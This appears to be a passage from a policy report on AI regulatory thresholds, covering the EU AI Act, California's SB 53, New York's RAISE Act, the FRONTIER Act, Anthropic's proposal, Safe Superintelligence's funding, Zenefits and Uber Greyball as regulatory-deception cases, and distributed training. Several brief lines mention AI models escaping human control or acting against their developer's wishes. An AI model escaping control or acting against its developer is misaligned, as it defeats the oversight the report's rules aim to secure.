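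The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, perhaps because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests that weekend.

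One set of requests asked about safety, security and outside testing, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that the Commission didn't name any recipients, so it isn't known whether Mistral was among them. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, and it is unclear whether it has since opened formal proceedings against anyone.

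Neither set appears to have been a search for unreported training runs. In the second, the Commission wrote to developers with visible gaps in their public documents, and it might find an unreported run the same way. A developer that released a strong model with no sign of having notified the Commission would leave a similar gap. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office, and a panel of scientific advisers can alert it to a model that may carry systemic risk.

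### Whether 10^25 is too low

Experts and member governments have asked the Commission to raise the threshold, which it could do without a new law. Mistral's position on the number isn't clear from its recent announcements. The case for raising the threshold is that 10^25 FLOP no longer identifies the most advanced models. xAI passed ten times that amount in early 2025. On the general index cited by Tom's Hardware, Large 4 scored 38, behind at least five Chinese open models, the best of which scored 46. Under the current threshold, a company with 3,800 chips may have to meet the same safety duties as one with hundreds of thousands.

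Large 4's cybersecurity results weaken that case. It scored 82% on a test of finding and fixing real software flaws, the highest of any model, though some leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the tasks. Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, according to news.at. The company also says its methods let its models match others with much less compute. If so, a higher threshold would miss more of the models that regulators want to examine.

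A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt almost the whole middle tier. Mistral's cluster would need about 11 months to reach it at 40% utilisation. For models that are far behind, the right to contest a classification is better than a higher threshold, because the Commission can consider what each model can do. However, a small developer still bears the cost of making its case and has to meet the duties in the meantime.

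## Safe Superintelligence and American rules based on revenue or spending

The EU uses a model's training compute to decide which developers have the strictest duties. California, New York and Illinois also consider the developer's revenue, and two federal proposals from 2026 add its spending on AI. The difference matters most for a company like Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has little revenue but may well spend heavily on AI. SSI has raised about $7 billion and apparently had nothing on sale by early December 2026.

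### Safe Superintelligence's money and chips

Ilya Sutskever left his job as OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross has since left for Meta. The company says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Globes' Hebrew edition puts the staff at just over 50, including some in Tel Aviv.

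| Date | Investment | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | Reportedly $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

The first row comes from Fortune (2025) and the second from The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia did not say how much it invested in 2026. The $5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, as cited in Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. The three rounds add up to $8 billion, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion, so at least one figure is probably rough.

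SSI had no revenue in February 2025, according to Fortune, and still had no product in July 2026, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). There is no public sign that it has earned anything from customers since.

SSI's first known compute supplier was Google, which announced in April 2025 that SSI would use TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor in SSI. The 2026 deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and will raise its compute "by an order of magnitude", according to NVIDIA (2026). Dina reports that SSI expects this increase within 12 months. Neither company has said how many chips SSI had before, so outsiders cannot calculate what a tenfold increase would amount to.

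SSI can afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP. A year's contract for enough H100s costs about $600 million, and SSI had raised five times that before the Nvidia deal. But there is no public evidence that it has crossed 10^26 or even 10^25. When the deal was announced, Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer would allow it to do so, which suggests that its largest runs were still to come.

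Investor Gavin Baker of Atreides said in August 2026 that SSI would launch its first language model by the end of that month. No launch appears to have followed. Globes' Hebrew edition describes speculation that the model can update its own parameters while it reads a document, whereas existing models stop learning once their training ends. If that is right, the model will be harder to measure against a compute threshold. American rules generally count later training by the developer, but it isn't clear whether they would count learning that happens while customers use the model.

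### Other laboratories with more money than sales

Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, has a similar arrangement with Nvidia. Nvidia has invested in the company, and the two have agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. That is as much power as xAI's two Colossus sites had combined in mid-2026, and it would take Thinking Machines well out of the middle tier. Unlike SSI, which sells nothing, Thinking Machines sells a service that lets customers adapt existing models.

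Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company released its first model, Beam, in October 2026 and lets anyone download it. Nvidia had already invested $800 million in the company. A few days after the release, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was discussing a larger investment or a takeover, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026). One option was for Nvidia to hire the staff and license the technology without buying the company.

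Project Prometheus, which works on AI for engineering and manufacturing, is closer to a wealthy individual developing AI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that it had $6.2 billion in funding, partly from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who runs it with the scientist Vik Bajaj. Neither Reflection nor Prometheus is publicly known to have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

### California's two classes of developer

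California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties, and all of its civil penalties, apply only to large frontier developers.

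| Provision of SB 53 | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model when releasing it | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each release | No | Yes |
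| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Other provisions protect whistleblowers.

The last row comes from section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which makes only large frontier developers liable for the penalty. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. California's attorney general might use the state's general law against unlawful business practices, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Even a $1 million penalty is less than 1% of the cost of renting chips for a 10^26 run.

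If SSI trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and kept it internal, it would have almost nothing to report in California. The duty to publish starts when a developer releases a model. Until then, a frontier developer without $500 million in revenue has to report serious incidents and avoid false statements, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the model exists. So a rich laboratory could legally leave such a run unreported.

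SB 53's revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so some rich individuals meet it who otherwise wouldn't. When xAI trained Grok-3, Musk also controlled X and SpaceX, so their revenue would have counted if SB 53 had been in force. The revenue of Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, counts in the same way if he controls both it and Project Prometheus. Neither Blue Origin's revenue nor the terms of Bezos's stake in Prometheus are public.

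A large investor is an affiliate only if it controls the company. At SSI's 2025 valuation, $5 billion would buy roughly 15% of the company, which would not normally give Nvidia control. If Nvidia took over Reflection, Nvidia's revenue would immediately put Reflection above $500 million, though Reflection would still need a training run above 10^26 operations before SB 53 applied. If Nvidia only hired Reflection's staff and licensed its technology, Reflection might keep its small-company status.

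### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. A laboratory with no customers could easily have met that threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended law instead uses California's $500 million revenue threshold.

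The amended Act also has the 10^26 threshold and is somewhat stricter than SB 53 in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers were due to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News.

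Illinois's SB 315 also sets its revenue threshold at $500 million. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes both states' laws as inspired by SB 53. The shared threshold makes compliance simpler for developers, but it also means that a company below it in one state is below it in all three.

Singer and colleagues count which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether lawmakers should update the definitions.

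### Complaints and enforcement

The best-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune reported that month. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards at that level, in case the model acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them.

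OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said the safeguards were meant for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could do so.

The complaint relied on the duty to follow a published framework, which applies only to large frontier developers, so nobody could make the same complaint about a company like SSI. As of early December 2026, California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty or lawsuit under SB 53, against OpenAI or anyone else. The law had been in effect for 11 months, and incident reports are confidential, so an investigation could be under way without the public knowing.

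### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill with three classes of developer. Developers in all three classes must exceed 10^26 FLOP. To enter either of the two higher classes, a developer must also meet tests for both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

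| Class | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each released model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration, regular reports on internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier |

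Each class also has the duties of the classes below it. Affiliates count toward both financial tests, as they do toward revenue in California. The developer recalculates its totals at the start of every month, so a fast-growing company could change class much sooner than under SB 53, which uses the previous calendar year.

The $50 million revenue threshold is low. It averages less than $17 million a year over three years, which a laboratory with one moderately popular product would soon exceed. But a laboratory with no sales can spend any amount without becoming "large". SSI would be in that position unless interest on its unspent money counts as revenue. The bill doesn't define gross revenues, and $3 billion earning 4% interest would bring in $120 million a year, enough to exceed the threshold.

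The spending test is better defined. It covers what a developer pays for development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company's accounts treat the money as a running cost or as an investment, so a developer can't lower its total by buying chips and spreading their cost over several years. According to Globes' Hebrew edition, much of Nvidia's investment in SSI will probably return to Nvidia as payment for chips. Under the FRONTIER Act, the part of that money that SSI uses for AI development would count as spending.

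The bill is tougher than SB 53 on developers that aren't large. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A startup that released a model above 10^26 FLOP without the required report could owe up to $30 million after 30 days. The commerce secretary could also order any frontier developer to suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Ignoring such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

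Registration comes closest to a duty to report a training run. A large developer couldn't develop a frontier model without a current statement on file with the Commerce Department, and a privately held developer would have to name every owner of 5% or more. That would be useful when a company's ownership is as unclear as Megaspeed's. The penalty for operating without a current statement is only $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. A laboratory without revenue would again not have to register or publish a report for an unreleased model.

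An official could raise the bill's compute and money thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. That would help if 10^26 FLOP became routine for harmless models, but not if better algorithms allowed dangerous ones to be trained with less compute.

Trahan's office says the bill aims to override state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If it did, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue but little AI spending would no longer count as large, while one with $300 million in revenue and heavy AI spending would. The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

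### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) published its own plan in June, mainly for the federal government. It sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's. A developer above it would have duties only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Because of the word "or", Anthropic's plan would treat a company without customers very differently than the FRONTIER Act would. SSI would have to comply if it trained a model above 10^25 FLOPs and spent more than $1 billion in a year. It may soon spend that much, since $5 billion spread over four years averages $1.25 billion a year. However, Anthropic doesn't say how to count a large purchase of chips. If only the chips' yearly depreciation counted, SSI might stay below $1 billion for longer.

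The revenue test is narrower than California's because it counts only AI revenue and the proposal doesn't mention affiliates. Blue Origin's rocket revenue wouldn't count toward Project Prometheus's total. A billionaire's laboratory would have duties only if its own AI revenue or spending were high enough.

Under the plan, developers would test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, escape human control, or automate research that makes those dangers worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each major model they release, and a risk report at least every six months. The risk reports would also cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the released ones, so a laboratory couldn't avoid reporting on such a model just by delaying its release. An independent evaluator would review the reports.

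Anthropic wants penalties to rise with a company's worldwide revenue. This works badly for companies covered only by the spending test, because a fine set as a percentage of revenue would be zero for a company with no revenue. The EU avoids this problem by allowing fines of up to €15 million for companies with small turnover. However, Anthropic's list of possible remedies includes a ban on releasing further models, which might worry a laboratory before its first launch more than a fine would.

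The plan has no legal force, and no legislature appears to have adopted its two-part test by early December 2026. Anthropic would have to comply with it, but many smaller competitors would not. Anthropic also argues that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the company's proposal.

### Three developers under four sets of rules

This example uses three hypothetical developers, none of which has affiliates with significant revenue. The first is a startup that has no revenue, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI and has just trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The second is a billionaire's laboratory that has made one training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The third is an established firm that has $300 million in annual revenue and has made a training run of just over 10^26 FLOP.

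| Rules | Startup without revenue | Billionaire's laboratory | Firm with $300 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the model is on the EU market | Must notify; safety duties | Must notify; safety duties | Must notify; safety duties |
| SB 53 | Basic duties, no civil penalty | None | Basic duties, no civil penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Basic duties, with penalties | None | Basic duties, with penalties; more if it has spent $1 billion in three years |
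| Anthropic's proposal | Full duties | None | None, unless it spends more than $1 billion a year |

The American rules differ widely in what they would require of Safe Superintelligence. The startup spends more than twice SB 53's revenue limit, but it has only basic duties in California and would have only basic duties under the FRONTIER Act. Of the four, only Anthropic's plan would require it to publish a risk assessment before releasing anything.

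The billionaire's laboratory has no duties under any American rule. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $46 million on reserved H100s at November 2026 prices, or $120 million with a typical year's contract. Both figures are far below the threshold in Anthropic's spending test. The owner would have to notify the European Commission if the laboratory released the model in Europe, but could use it privately in the United States without telling anyone.

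The third firm would probably become "large" under the FRONTIER Act. If it pays $600 million a year for enough chips to complete a 10^26-operation training run in 100 days, its total spending reaches $1 billion after 20 months. It remains an ordinary frontier developer under California's law because its revenue is $200 million below the threshold for a large one.

### Do these tests burden small firms or miss rich ones?

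David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to Anthropic's plan, arguing that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden small companies. His objection would be reasonable if compute were the only test, because a startup can raise the money for such a training run in a single round and might then also have to pay for outside evaluations and a serious security programme.

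But Anthropic's plan covers only developers that also meet a financial test. A startup with a $60 million chip contract and $20 million in revenue would have no duties under it, even if its model far exceeded 10^25. The objection applies much better to the EU's rule, which has no such exemption. It still partly applies to Anthropic's plan, because a future agency could bring in smaller firms. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria every year, and expects that a test of a model's abilities might eventually be better than one based on compute. However, the plan also calls for limits on the agency's discretion.

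Others worry that revenue tests miss well-funded laboratories, and SSI is a real example. Still, revenue has some advantages as a test. Companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes, and it roughly indicates how many people use their products. A revenue test also spares universities and young companies from rules written for OpenAI or Google.

However, some of the risks these laws address arise before a developer earns any revenue from a model. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a developer can lose control of one while using it internally. A company that intends to go straight to superintelligence without selling weaker models would reach its most dangerous stage with little revenue. SB 53 requires some developers to assess internal risks, but that requirement doesn't apply to such a company.

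The exemption for small firms is also much harder to justify at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^25. Every developer that crosses the higher threshold has spent roughly $100 million or more on one model, which is more than most startups ever raise. A revenue test there mainly exempts well-funded companies that haven't started selling. A spending test would cover them, and Congress could add one to the FRONTIER Act by changing "both" to "either" in its definition of a large developer. Because the revenue threshold is only $50 million over three years, that change would cover nearly every company with a 10^26 run, so lawmakers might want to raise the revenue figure at the same time.

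## Zenefits and Uber: venture-backed companies that deceived regulators

There is no public evidence that any of the developers described so far has concealed a threshold-scale training run from a regulator. xAI boasted about its chips, and DeepSeek published the figures that reveal V4-Pro's training compute. Safe Superintelligence has no duty to tell California about a model it keeps internal. The rules are very new, so an early case might not have come to light yet.

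The closest evidence on whether a startup would conceal a run comes from other industries. Zenefits sold health insurance, and Uber sells car rides. Both grew quickly on *venture capital*, money that investment funds put into young companies in exchange for shares. Many middle-tier AI developers also depend on it. Unlike xAI, which defended its unpermitted turbines openly in court, Zenefits and Uber hid what they were doing from regulators.

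### Zenefits and the 52 hours

Zenefits started in San Francisco in January 2013. It gave small companies free payroll and hiring software and earned commissions when they bought health insurance through Zenefits. Those commissions made up more than 90% of its revenue, according to the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2017) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell their investors. By mid-2015 Zenefits had almost 1,500 employees.

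Anyone who sells health insurance in California needs a licence. Applicants had to spend 52 hours on an approved course before the exam, and certify under penalty of perjury that they had done so. In June 2013 Parker Conrad, the co-founder and chief executive of Zenefits, gave some employees a program he had written for himself, which made it look as though they had completed the hours. Employees who used it still had to pass the exam. Managers passed the program on, and about 100 employees had received instructions for it by mid-2015. Conrad told his head of sales to stop using it in summer 2014, but neither of them told anyone else, and many new employees still received it until late 2015.

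Zenefits also let people sell insurance while they waited for their licences, which could take weeks or months to arrive. The company later estimated that employees who may have lacked the right licence had sold nearly 2,000 of its roughly 8,000 California policies since January 2014.

Rival brokers complained, and regulators in Washington State and California opened investigations in 2015. That November, Zenefits learned that a news story about its licences was about to appear, and it reported its own violations to regulators across the country. The same month, a senior manager told the company's lawyers about Conrad's program. Conrad resigned in February 2016. His successor was David Sacks, who ten years later objected to Anthropic's proposed compute threshold. Fortune (2016) obtained a memo in which Sacks told staff how employees had avoided the required hours.

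| Consequence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Zenefits' penalty in California | $7 million, half of it suspended |
| Zenefits' penalties in all states, including California | More than $11 million, about $3.6 million of it suspended |
| Zenefits' penalty from the SEC | $450,000 |
| Conrad's payment to the SEC | About $534,000 (a $160,000 penalty, $350,000 in returned gains, and interest) |
| Fall in the value of Conrad's shares | About $67 million |
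| Fall in Zenefits' implied valuation | About $2.5 billion, from $4.5 billion to $2.0 billion |

The California Department of Insurance's *Insurance commissioner's enforcement action against Zenefits results in multi-million dollar penalty* (2016) attributes $4 million of the state's penalty to the study hours and $3 million to the licences. The department suspended half the total because the company had reported itself and replaced its chief executive.

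The fall in valuation was more than 200 times the fines, but it was a negotiated figure, and the company lost no cash from it. In June 2016 Zenefits gave its investors more shares, and in return they dropped all claims over the program. Conrad and other holders of ordinary shares bore the loss, since the investors' stakes grew.

The SEC's case concerned Zenefits's statements to investors, and the agency alleged negligence rather than deliberate fraud. Axios (2017) describes the case as the SEC's first action against a private technology company worth more than $1 billion. Neither Zenefits nor Conrad admitted or denied the findings. By then Conrad had founded another software company, Rippling, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Zenefits, Co-Founder to Pay $1M for Misleading Investors* (2017).

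### Uber and Greyball

Uber's app matches passengers with drivers who use their own cars, which brought the company into conflict with taxi licensing rules in many cities. From 2014 it used an internal tool called Greyball to hide its service from officials trying to enforce those rules. It used Greyball in Boston, Paris and Las Vegas, and in countries including Australia, China, Italy and South Korea. Uber's lawyers had approved the tool, according to the New York Times investigation quoted by OODA Loop.

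The newspaper published its story in March 2017. Four current and former employees had described the tool to its reporters and supplied documents, according to the passage Gruber (2017) quotes. Within days, Uber barred its staff from using Greyball against local regulators (DW, *Uber bans secret deception tool*, 2017).

Portland, Oregon, carried out the most detailed investigation. Uber had begun operating there in December 2014 without permission. The city found that the company had blocked 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and had refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers, according to Fortune (2017). Its transportation bureau wrote that Uber had "sullied its own reputation", but the city imposed no penalty. Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017) suggests that this was partly because Uber had answered the city's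 subpoena and officials found no sign that it was still using the tool on them.

The US Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation into Uber, according to Fortune's *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (May 2017). It isn't clear how the investigation ended.

In June 2017 Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, resigned after several of the company's largest investors demanded it. Greyball was one of the scandals that led to the demand. Former staff had also complained of sexual harassment, and a rival had sued Uber over self-driving car technology.

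Uber went public in May 2019 and raised more than $8 billion. A month earlier, it had disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating another cover-up, in which Uber concealed for a year that a computer break-in had exposed the data of millions of passengers, according to Fox Business' *The Latest* (2019).

The two companies fared very differently, probably more because of what each depended on than because of how serious its deception was. Almost all of Zenefits' revenue came from work that required a state licence, so insurance regulators had power over the whole business. Uber operated in hundreds of cities and could survive losing a few. Zenefits had also misled its investors about its main source of income. Uber's investors knew it was fighting taxi regulators, although it isn't clear how many of them knew about Greyball.

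### Why investors fund companies that break rules

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) count Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy-sports site DraftKings among companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan.

A company of this kind often starts operating without permission, relying on a generous reading of the law or breaking it. It then grows as fast as it can, usually at a loss, hoping to be "too big to ban" by the time regulators respond. If they do respond, it mobilizes its users. When New York's mayor wanted to limit Uber in 2015, the company used its app to rally passengers and drivers, and city hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The mayor dropped the plan. A credible promise not to enforce the law helps the company as much as a change in the law would.

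Investors can lose only what they put in, and Pollman told The Regulatory Review that a few big successes drive venture capital returns. She also said that investors may accept legal uncertainty when the opportunity is large. In her 2019 article *Corporate Disobedience*, she accepts that directors breach their duties when they knowingly break the law, but argues that corporate lawbreaking has sometimes led to better laws. *Startup Governance*, also from 2019, describes founders, investors and employees with overlapping roles and conflicting interests, which can leave nobody supervising the company properly.

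Zenefits doesn't fit the theory well, because it had no plan to change how states license insurance brokers. Before the company raised $500 million in May 2015, one of its investors asked how many employees had lacked licences, for how long, and what the penalties might be. Zenefits replied that it was more than 90% compliant and that past violations might lead to fines of $5,000 to $10,000. The investors were willing to overlook violations they thought were small, but they relied on Zenefits for information about the size of the violations.

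Investors want rapid growth, which gives a company a reason to skip any rule that slows it down. At both Zenefits and Uber, investors also forced the founder to resign, but only after journalists had exposed the company. A billionaire who funds a training run alone has no investors to push for growth or force a resignation. DeepSeek's founder was in that position for about three years.

### How well the comparison fits a training run

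Uber's customers were its best defence, and a developer with an unreported training run would have no equivalent. Passengers noticed when a city tried to ban Uber, but few people would notice or care whether a company had notified the European Commission. The strategy Barry and Pollman describe also depends on publicity, and a company can't rally public support for something it is hiding. Greyball was the secret part of Uber's campaign, and Uber banned its use against regulators within days of the news story about it.

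Users might well defend a finished model if a regulator tried to withdraw it, but they would be defending the product, which the developer could have offered them after reporting the training run.

Taxi rules were also local and often unpopular, since many limited the number of cabs, which protected existing taxi companies. Uber could begin in a friendly city and use its success there to put pressure on the next. Barry and Pollman note that companies have done much worse against national laws, especially in federal courts. Napster, a music-sharing service, lost a copyright case in federal court and went bankrupt. The EU's rule covers 27 countries, so a developer that wants European customers cannot start in a more lenient member country.

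Low penalties seem to make evasion more likely. Barry and Pollman argue that a company may treat a small fine as a running cost, while the threat of prison seriously deters its executives. Some American states make it a crime to transfer money without a licence, so mobile-payment companies have been more careful. In 2016, Portland fined Uber $2,000, the maximum for breaking the city's lobbying rules. AI startups also mainly face fines, which are usually capped at €15 million in the EU, and SB 53 sets no fines for startups with little revenue.

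An AI developer would gain less from deceiving regulators than Uber did. Uber couldn't have operated legally in many of its cities, so its business depended on breaking the rules. A developer that doesn't report a training run saves only the cost of the safety duties and avoids some scrutiny. Its models might be worth far more than anything Zenefits sold. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, at $32 billion in 2025, about seven times Zenefits' highest valuation. But that value comes from the models the company may build, and it could build them whether or not it reported a run.

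This suggests that developers have little reason to hide a run, but Zenefits had little reason to falsify study hours either. If all 100 employees had skipped the entire course, they would have saved 5,200 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. California's $4 million penalty was about $770 for each of those hours. The company can hardly have weighed the risk against the benefit. The founder found a shortcut, managers shared it, and nobody with the authority to stop it did so. An AI startup with a few dozen researchers and no compliance staff could fail to report a run through similar carelessness. However, a notification to the Commission is a single document, and a senior person would have to decide not to send it, whereas the Zenefits program spread from one employee to another.

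A developer close to the threshold might not need to conceal anything. Barry and Pollman write that a motivated entrepreneur can often create a legal grey area, and the EU's 30% margin for compute estimates already provides one. A developer could choose the most favourable assumptions it can defend, keep its calculations on file and argue its case if the Commission asked. That would be much closer to Uber's public approach to taxi law than to Greyball. It is probably more likely than concealment for a run just above 10^25 FLOP, but it wouldn't work for a run several times larger.

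### How long the deceptions lasted

Zenefits employees had been using Conrad's program for nearly two and a half years when the company's lawyers heard about it. The public learned about Greyball 27 months after Uber first used it in Portland. DeepSeek took about 16 months to replace V3 with V4, so at that pace a developer could have replaced a model before anyone discovered the failure to report it.

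In both cases, people inside the company helped expose the deception. About 100 people at Zenefits had received the program, and four at Uber spoke to reporters. Safe Superintelligence has just over 50 employees. Fewer people could reveal an unreported training run there, but a larger share of the company would probably know about it. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

These delays come only from deceptions that were discovered. Companies that kept their secret, or that considered deceiving a regulator and decided against it, aren't available to study. Two famous cases therefore can't establish how often startups deceive regulators or how likely they are to be caught. The known cases may also have been unusually easy to detect. Zenefits sold thousands of policies where rival brokers could see, and Uber had to deny officials rides one request at a time. An AI developer can train a model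 without dealing with the public until release.

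## Whether distributed training helps this tier most

Some policy analysts fear that distributed training will make unreported runs harder to find, because several small sites attract less attention than one large one. Most developers are interested in it for more ordinary reasons. Hyperscalers want more electricity than one site can supply, volunteer networks have no central site, and middle-tier developers may not find enough chips with one provider.

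The middle tier probably gets the smallest ordinary benefit from distributed training of the three. It would also gain the most from using distributed training to evade regulation, though probably only for runs near 10^25 FLOP.

### Hyperscalers and the search for power

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run on 10 gigawatts, about ten times what xAI's two Colossus sites had in mid-2026. Few places in the United States could supply that much, so Epoch AI spreads the run across 23 data centres in the eastern half of the country, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. About 3.7 million chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

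The sites would exchange data after every batch, as in ordinary training. Running about 1.8 million batches in 100 days leaves just under five seconds for each. To add no more than 5% to the training time, each exchange has to finish in a quarter of a second. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometres of fibre between the sites. Most of the remaining time is needed to send updates for a model of 72 trillion parameters, which would require 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

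That network would cost about $410 million, which is more than reserving the H100s for a 10^26 run but less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. At worst, the run would take five days longer than at a single site. A hyperscaler can therefore pay for fast links and avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus for as long as they can find the power. Several sites mean more permits, more things that can fail and more complicated software. A single campus would also suit any future training method that needs constant communication.

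Large developers already train across more than one site, on a smaller scale. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centres aren't public. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

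### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's newest method, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), deals mainly with chip failures. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop the whole run. This method divides the chips into groups that train without waiting for one another. Each group sends parts of its model to a central program, which merges them once a minimum number of groups have sent theirs, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails drops out and picks up the merged model when it returns.

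*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get without building new fibre. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. The method can also combine older and newer chips in one run.

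Tolerating failures helps the largest developers most. The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. The system spent 40% of its time on useful work with all the chips in one group, and 86% with the chips split into 16 groups. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips. At the simulated failure rate, a chip fails every 13 seconds among 2.4 million, but only every three hours among the 2,900 H100s that a middle-tier developer needs for a 10^25 run.

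### How much quality extra sites cost

A developer that can't afford dedicated fibre between its sites can exchange data only rarely, and the model gets worse as more sites take part. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training many small models with DiLoCo. Each copy of a model stood for one site, and the copies exchanged data every 30 batches. The table shows how much higher or lower the finished model's prediction error was than with ordinary training.

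| Model size | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo's performance disadvantage against ordinary training shrinks as models grow. With two copies of the model, it disappeared at 2.4 billion parameters, and runs at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed that DiLoCo could do slightly better.

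A 1% difference in error matters more than it seems, because error falls slowly as compute increases. In the same experiments, using 3.4 times as much compute reduced error by only about 5%. Epoch AI concludes that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It compares against DiLoCo with one copy, which did slightly better than ordinary training, so the penalty relative to ordinary training is a little smaller.

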